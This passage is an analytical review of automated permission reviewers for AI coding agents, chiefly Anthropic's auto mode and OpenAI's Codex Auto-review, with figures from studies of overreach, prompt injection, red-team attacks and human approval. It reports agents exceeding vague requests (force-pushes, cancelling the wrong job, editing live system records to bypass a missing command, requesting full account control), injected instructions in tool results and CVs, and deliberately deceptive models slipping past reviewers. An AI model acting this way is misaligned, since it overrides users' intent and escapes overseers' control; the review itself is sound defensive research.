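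The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, since hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate scan checks the results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the explanations and results as well, the reviewer did worse on the company's overreach tests. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it caught the most overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

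Removing the results makes requests harder to judge in open-ended work, where the agent's next step often depends on what it has just read. In the earlier refund example, the user asks an agent to repay whoever sent money last week. The reviewer would see a payment to a named person but not the transaction list showing whether that person had sent money. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation for an agent that cancels a job the user never named, because the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

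Sub-agents need extra checks because the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorised in the sub-agent's context. The reviewer examines the task when the parent hands it over, and the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the parent.

### The March 2026 test results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on ordinary tool calls by its own employees, on real cases of overreach, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

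| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, the reviewer blocks far fewer harmless actions but lets more harmful ones through. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are overreach. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one of the ten. The two stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss one or two of the ten. Most refusals would still be mistakes (about 40 of 48), but this is tolerable because a refusal doesn't end the task, and the agent can often find another way.

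The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a reviewer to notice.

Anthropic says 17% is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for people who read every prompt carefully.

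### Deciding what a vague request covers

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting a shared copy of the code, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The reviewer treated this as permission for the agent's force-push, which replaces the shared history of the code with a new version. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as approval for the new one.

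Auto mode faces the same problem as specifying authority in advance, but at a later point. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't decided whether that includes a force-push, and may not know the question will arise. An owner setting permissions beforehand would have to guess. In auto mode, a model has to infer the answer instead, but with the exact command as input.

Auto mode reduces the problem. According to Anthropic, the reviewer first checks whether the action is on the block list, then looks for an exception, and only then considers what the user intended. The user's wording therefore matters mainly for riskier actions. Reading a second repository to find a bug, for example, shouldn't require the reviewer to decide whether the user consented, even if the user never mentioned that repository.

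For those steps, Anthropic instructs the reviewer model to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The misses show that the model doesn't apply these rules consistently. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change made the reviewer worse overall.

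The reviewer does better when the user's request includes an explicit limit. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked this because the role didn't match the request. With a request like "sort out my release", the reviewer has no explicit limit to compare the agent's actions with.

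*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded authority various defences leave open, measured auto mode's decisions on individual tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction to make it came from the user's own input. This is reasonable if users know what they are asking for, but an owner who wants firmer limits has to write them separately. In August 2026, Anthropic described a category of actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. Organisations can add their own actions to this category.

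### A test with deliberately ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this kind of judgement in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 routine maintenance requests: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The cluster also has jobs with very similar names that belong to other tickets or other people.

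The requests range from an explicit command to a hint that a job "could use attention". They also vary in how many targets they describe and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule, based on ticket number, owner and environment, determines which targets the user has authorised. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on simulated systems and used another model to check each state-changing action against the rule. A person reviewed 50 of these checks and agreed with 44.

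| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that went to the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Auto mode hardly improved the final outcome. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks, a difference of four tasks. Restarting services accounted for all of the overall gain.

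The 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17% because the tasks differed. Ji and colleagues designed their requests so that permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The researchers say the comparison shows how much the error rate depends on the tasks, not that Anthropic's measurements were flawed. Nobody knows how often agents face such easily confused targets in practice, but Anthropic's log includes an agent that was told to cancel the user's job and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which may not have been the job the user meant.

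The reviewer also couldn't look up who owned a job, so it had no good way to tell a colleague's job from the user's. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relied on the size of the operation instead. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target, and 77.6% when it described targets most broadly. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, since the mix of tasks differed between the two groups. They also say that the confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap, but the intervals they print (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%) do overlap.

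Some of the wrongly blocked actions may reflect disagreements about what the user's words authorise rather than mistakes by the reviewer. AmPermBench treats "my stale job could use attention" as permission to cancel the job, but under Anthropic's rules a remark like that might well not count as an instruction. The researchers had to decide what a vague sentence authorises before they could score the reviewer, and another team might have decided differently. The agent also retried some blocked commands one at a time, so a single disagreement could count several times.

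The 51 unsafe file edits went through because auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, where the simulated systems kept records of jobs and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those records directly. An owner can usually reverse a bad edit to source code, but an edit to a file that controls a live system may take effect before anyone looks at it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems published in October, found that file operations inside the project still skipped the reviewer in version 2.1.288. Anthropic excludes some protected locations from automatic approval.

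Anthropic's long article of August 2026 describes changes that give the reviewer more facts, though it does not mention AmPermBench. For instance, the reviewer now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. When the agent is about to publish code, the system tells the reviewer whether the destination is public. These facts come from the system rather than from the agent, much as Parkinson and colleagues recommend for explanations shown to an owner. They would not have helped the reviewer determine who owned a cluster job.

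### Codex and review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI fixes more of the agent's authority in advance. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it needs no approval to read files, edit one chosen folder or run local commands, but can't use the network. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent can decide in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who answers the request, but not the sandbox itself.

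*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person therefore had to answer three questions instead of 720. The ratio depends heavily on the sandbox. If an agent sends many harmless requests to the reviewer, OpenAI advises the agent's owner to widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding a neighbouring folder, before trying to make the reviewer more lenient.

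OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It sees the results of relevant tool calls and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could in principle check who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic found that extra material made its reviewer worse. OpenAI has not published a similar comparison, so it is unclear which choice is better or whether the answer depends on the model.

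After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. A user who disagrees can select the refused action and allow one retry. That approval covers only the exact action and does not extend to later requests, which makes it about the narrowest grant in any of the deployed products. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy forbids such actions even with the user's approval.

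Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had already approved. This figure measures agreement with users, not correctness. If some users had approved without reading, a few of the refusals may have been right. On synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or stealing data. The refusal rate for injections fell to 90.2% when the researchers included those aimed at deleting or altering data. They say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged that the damage wasn't serious, and that they often agreed with that judgment.

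OpenAI's miss rate on overreach was 9.7% and Anthropic's was 17%, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. Neither rate measures how often an agent exceeds a vague request without being caught.

### Results against deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired two outside companies to attack auto mode before making it the default. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used a first set of successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested the new version on a second set. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had no access to the second set, so the improvement probably isn't limited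 to the attacks it studied.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against both companies' products. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each on several models.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

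The perfect score for auto mode is weak evidence of how well its reviewer works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The Codex figures are more informative. Attacks succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review than with full access, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. The comparison between the companies also needs care, because Anthropic paid for the test, Trajectory Labs built the browser connection used in place of either company's own, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review afterward.

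OpenAI acknowledges that people and automated attackers have misled its reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved, but does not report how often. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Predicting the user's own decision

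Both companies' reviewers compare an action with the user's words and a written policy. Wu and colleagues' model, described earlier, instead predicts what a particular person would decide about sharing data.

The study's 205 participants each answered 20 permission questions in areas such as travel, health and finance. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that one time. Answers varied greatly by subject, with people choosing to always share in 55.6% of cases about entertainment and 22.2% of cases about finance. Most people answered fairly consistently within a subject. Older people gave fewer standing permissions, and people who used AI more gave more.

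Some requests included data that the task did not need. When participants recognised this, they refused to share the data 62.5% of the time. When they wrongly thought it was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. People evidently care whether a task needs their data, but often can't tell. As with the phone model, a system trained on such answers will reproduce people's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues used 7,563 decisions by 181 of these people for the predictions. The model's overall accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 69.3% for allowing every request, since people had allowed 5,244 of them. Without any of the person's own answers, the model did slightly worse than allowing every request, but with answers to between one and four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

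The model made both kinds of error at about the same rate. It would have shared 15.2% of the items people wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8% of the items they were willing to share, which amounts to roughly 350 wrongful grants and 780 wrongful refusals in the whole data set. Error rates varied by subject and by user. In finance, the model would have withheld 28.3% of the items people were willing to share, and in social matters it would have shared 23.3% of the items they wanted to withhold. It was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best, but only 69.7% of the time for the fifth it predicted worst.

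The model's high-confidence predictions, which were more accurate, covered only about a quarter of the decisions. The study also left out every answer that applied to only one occasion. People gave those answers when they expected their decision to depend on the circumstances, so they are probably the hardest to predict and the most like the requests that come up during an open-ended task.

Past preferences seem most useful for setting limits that hold across tasks, such as never sharing a passport number. They are less useful for deciding whether "clean up the PR" includes a force-push, since the same user might want it on one project and strongly object to it on another.

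### From an option to the default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. From 14 August, it was the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and API users still had to switch it on until version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, whatever the plan.

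On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. Auto-review in Codex remained optional. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a blog post about the August release, describes a new command-line option that lets users turn on auto-review without editing a settings file.

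According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores any instruction in a repository's own settings to turn on auto mode. This prevents whoever wrote the repository from choosing how closely the user supervises the agent, although the session may start in auto mode anyway now that it is the default.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems. To follow this advice, a user has to know before the session starts, or notice during it, that the work will reach a live system. An agent investigating a failed build may reach one several hours after the user has stopped watching.

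## Experiments comparing human approval, automated review and standing rules

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally assumes that people judge an agent's actions better than auto mode does, but Anthropic found in its own large experiment that auto mode judged them better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which people stopped most overreach when they had to approve every action, and less when they had written standing rules beforehand. The prompts in the two experiments were very different, which may explain why the results seem to conflict on how well people review prompts.

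### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

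| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so if they had checked everything after auto mode, the share stopped would have risen to 89.6%. Anthropic gives the 800, the six and the two success totals; the other numbers follow by subtraction.

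The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits the studies of habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If the timing depended on the length of the session, the people who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest from the start.

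Repetition can't explain most of the failures. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved.

A bigger worry is that the testers had no stake in the project, so some may have noticed the command without caring what it did. Developers might not be more careful with their own code, judging by *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action. The survey asked about approvals in general, so it doesn't show that the same people would let an agent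 wipe their own project.

It is also unclear who the testers were. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in August 2026. Developers would probably find a dangerous command easier to recognise.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product. It doesn't list the commands, so readers can't tell whether they resembled the actions that auto mode already has to block under its written policy. The study also scored only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode rarely blocked calls wrongly in the March test, which suggests that it wasn't blocking everything.

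The 89% also applies only to commands whose text reveals the danger, since Anthropic's testers had only that text to judge by. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He imagines a malicious software package with instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the tool it calls steals the user's data. Caper, a system described in *Shall We Approve?*, tries to catch such cases by running each shell command in a sandboxed copy first. An approver then judges what the command changed, and Caper undoes the changes if the approver rejects them.

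### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

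Here people had their own work at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including 63 with serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% for manual mode (63 in 1,000) and 2.4% for auto mode (63 in 2,625), even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage, and Anthropic gives no figures that would settle it.

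Users also chose their mode, and auto mode was not yet available to everyone in May and June. The people using it may have differed from other users in their projects and habits, and may have had better backups.

Using a model as the grader may also have biased the comparison toward auto mode. In the March test, auto mode's reviewer had often wrongly assumed that the user agreed to a dangerous action. A grader that made the same mistake would mark the action as requested and leave it out of the count, making auto mode look safer than it was. This is conjecture, since Anthropic doesn't say which model did the grading or whether people checked its scores. The comparison gives reason to doubt that manual approval is much safer in practice, but it is weak evidence that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

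### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

In Yan's study, 113 people who did not work in software used an online testing service to supervise an assistant for one simulated day, which included emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

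One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to pass to the person. The third group first set four standing rules, choosing whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first, or was never allowed to spend money, send or publish information, delete things, or access private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without asking the person.

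| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The groups completed nearly all the necessary actions, so standing rules did not make up for blocking less overreach by allowing more work to get done.

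The rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but the time saved was uncertain. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Each rule-writer spent about 98 seconds on average answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the rules. If the rules didn't need revising, they wouldn't have to spend those 31 seconds again the next day, so the saving might grow with use, as Yan expects.

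Yan's automated reviewer could allow an action or ask the person, but it couldn't block anything. It referred all seven overreach actions to the person, so the 53.9% in the table's middle column is the rate at which people refused them. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three necessary actions: the airport ride, the deletion of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary. Seven actions are far too few to measure a reviewer's accuracy. Yan's results conflict with Anthropic's on how often people refuse, but not with Anthropic's finding that a model can catch what people approve.

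### Where the standing rules failed

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and automatic approval for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories, which left them with much the same job as people who had no rules.

As a result, the rules referred most overreach actions to people as prompts. The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their rules blocked 31, allowed 15 automatically and turned 199 into prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for about 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

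Rules blocked two-thirds of the 46 actions they settled without a prompt, while one-third of the actions that reached a person were blocked. This isn't a fair comparison, because people who wrote "never" presumably felt strongly. Hardly anyone in this experiment set firm rules in advance, so the results don't show that such rules protect people poorly.

When prompted about overreach, people with standing rules approved 66.8% of requests, compared with 40.3% for people who reviewed each action. Part of this gap arose because anyone who had written "never" for private data got no prompt about it, which removed some likely refusals. But across all 245 actions, prompted or not, 60% went ahead under standing rules and 40% under individual approval. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, but among those who joined earlier, when assignment was random, the gap in blocking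 was no smaller (25.0 points).

The experiment can't show why the rule-writers were more lenient. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, so a later prompt seemed a formality, but this is conjecture. Yan found that participants felt in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much overreach gets through.

### Why people refused 60% in one study and 14% in the other

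Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. This difference explains little of the gap, because the testers' refusal rate was only about 17% even early on. The share of prompts that deserved a refusal may matter more. In Yan's study, it was 7 in 18 for people who approved everything, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A participant who has just refused a request for a lounge pass has a reason to read the next request. Neither experiment varied this share, so its effect here is also conjecture.

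The wording differed too. Yan's prompts used phrases like "Read your private messages", while a shell command means little to someone who doesn't know its options. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in real products. The best evidence that a prompt's contents change decisions comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

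In one scenario, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Following a hidden instruction, the agent copies the raw invoices into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. Because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, a reviewer can see the problem only by learning what the report contains and what the user said at the start.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
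|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| User's original limits and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s |

People clearly refused more unsafe requests when they had more of the relevant facts. The benefit of rearranging those facts is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. People also took longer with the better screens. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, and few people would keep spending that long on each one when most requests are harmless.

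These results suggest that wording is only part of the explanation. Adding exact technical details helped, so detail isn't a problem in itself. People with the barest screen still refused 45% of unsafe requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also resembled Yan's participants in that their whole task was to judge an agent's requests.

Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers had come to do a coding study and the prompts interrupted it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Are You Sure?* how little people may notice when their attention is on a task. They had 303 people do ordinary jobs with an agent that an attacker had compromised, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions.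 Apart from a general disclaimer at the start, participants were not told to watch for attacks. Only 8.6% reported noticing anything odd. With a warning that interrupted the work whenever the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% did. People with technical expertise did no better than the rest.

That makes it plausible that supervision plays a role, but the size of its effect is still a guess. The study measured what people remembered noticing, not whether they refused a prompt, and no experiment covered here gave the same prompts to people with and without instructions to supervise.

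The kind of harm alone could account for a large difference. In Yan's first group, with the same people and instructions, 79% refused to let the assistant announce their trip publicly, while only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Both actions counted as overreach because the user had not asked for them, but most people would not mind the call. Anyone can decide whether they want strangers to know they are away, but judging a shell command takes technical knowledge, and whether it runs may not matter in a disposable test environment.

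Anthropic's commands were meant to be far more dangerous than a lounge pass, so danger alone can't have made people refuse. It is more likely that people refuse what they can recognise as harmful to themselves, particularly when someone has asked them to look for it. This explanation fits all four studies but remains conjecture until a single experiment varies both the instructions and the kind of harm. Neither 13.6% nor 59.6% is a general measure of human review.

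### Checking at chosen points in a task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing a few points at which an agent should stop and let the user confirm its work so far, so that the user needn't check every action or leave everything until the end. A check takes time even if everything is fine. Without one, an early mistake may spoil every later step, and the user has to find it and have the agent redo the rest. The method estimates how likely the agent is to get each step right and how long it takes to check, find an error and redo the work, then picks the stopping points that minimise the expected total time.

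One experiment compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end of the task. Forty-eight people tried both with a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent erred early, but made the task slightly longer when it erred near the end.

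The checks saved more time than they took because this agent was often wrong. In the shopping task, the method assumed that each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the agent would finish without an error only about a third of the time (0.875<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.34). Nearly every trial in the experiment contained a mistake. Harmful actions are much rarer than these mistakes, so the same calculation would lead to far fewer stops if the checks were for harm. Zhou and colleagues also measured time lost to errors that the agent could fix by redoing steps, but a later check can't undo an action such as emailing a file.

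The experiment supports asking people less often and about more at once. People spent 38% less time on each intermediate check than on a check at the end, because they had only the latest steps to consider. Participants also expected simple tasks such as filling a shopping cart to need few checks, but the agent often failed at them, which is a reason to be wary of what people decide beforehand.

### Deciding beforehand

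Yan's participants could set limits in advance by answering four plain-language questions with three options each, which is about as simple as such a method can be. They mostly chose not to decide in advance. In three of the categories, they chose "ask" for 87% of the rules, which was reasonable because each category included both necessary actions and overreach. For example, a single permission covered all spending, so no fixed answer could have been right. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and automatic approval would have let the agent buy the lounge pass.

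That doesn't explain everything. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule wouldn't have blocked anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know what the day would bring, but even people with a consistent preference often wanted to keep the decision open. Before writing the rules, the participants had answered two example questions about each category. In 22 cases, somebody gave the same firm answer both times, either "never" or "do it automatically", but only 11 of those answers became the matching rule.

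Some people later approved the kind of action they had ruled out. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" to an example later received a prompt about the corresponding overreach action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have had good reasons, since circumstances change what people want, but a firm rule would have held them to their earlier answer.

The developers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed sounded more decided, since many named limits they would never relax. But they were different people answering a different question, and their answers had no consequences, whereas a rule that takes effect may block something useful an hour later.

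People seem more willing to write rules when they have a particular request in front of them. People who tried Li and colleagues' ConLeash system often chose a standing permission with a boundary around the current request. Many Claude Code users have also written rules, but often very broad ones, since someone who writes a rule to stop an interruption has more reason to make it broad than safe. Yan suggests that software could track how a person answers "ask" prompts and propose a narrow rule for them to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient they have always approved. Before a person chooses "ask", an interface could also show how many prompts that setting is likely to produce.

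People may also find it easier to set a limit for one task than for a whole category of actions. In Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user states the limit in the request, as in "summary totals only". The researchers also built a monitor, an ordinary program that records where each file's contents came from and compares every outgoing action with that limit. When the monitor could block actions by itself, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. Without the comparison with the user's limit, unsafe runs rose from 6 to 27. Much of the protection therefore came from a limit set before the work began, and nobody had to predict which files the agent would use. But the researchers wrote the limits themselves, so the test doesn't show how often real users would think to state one.
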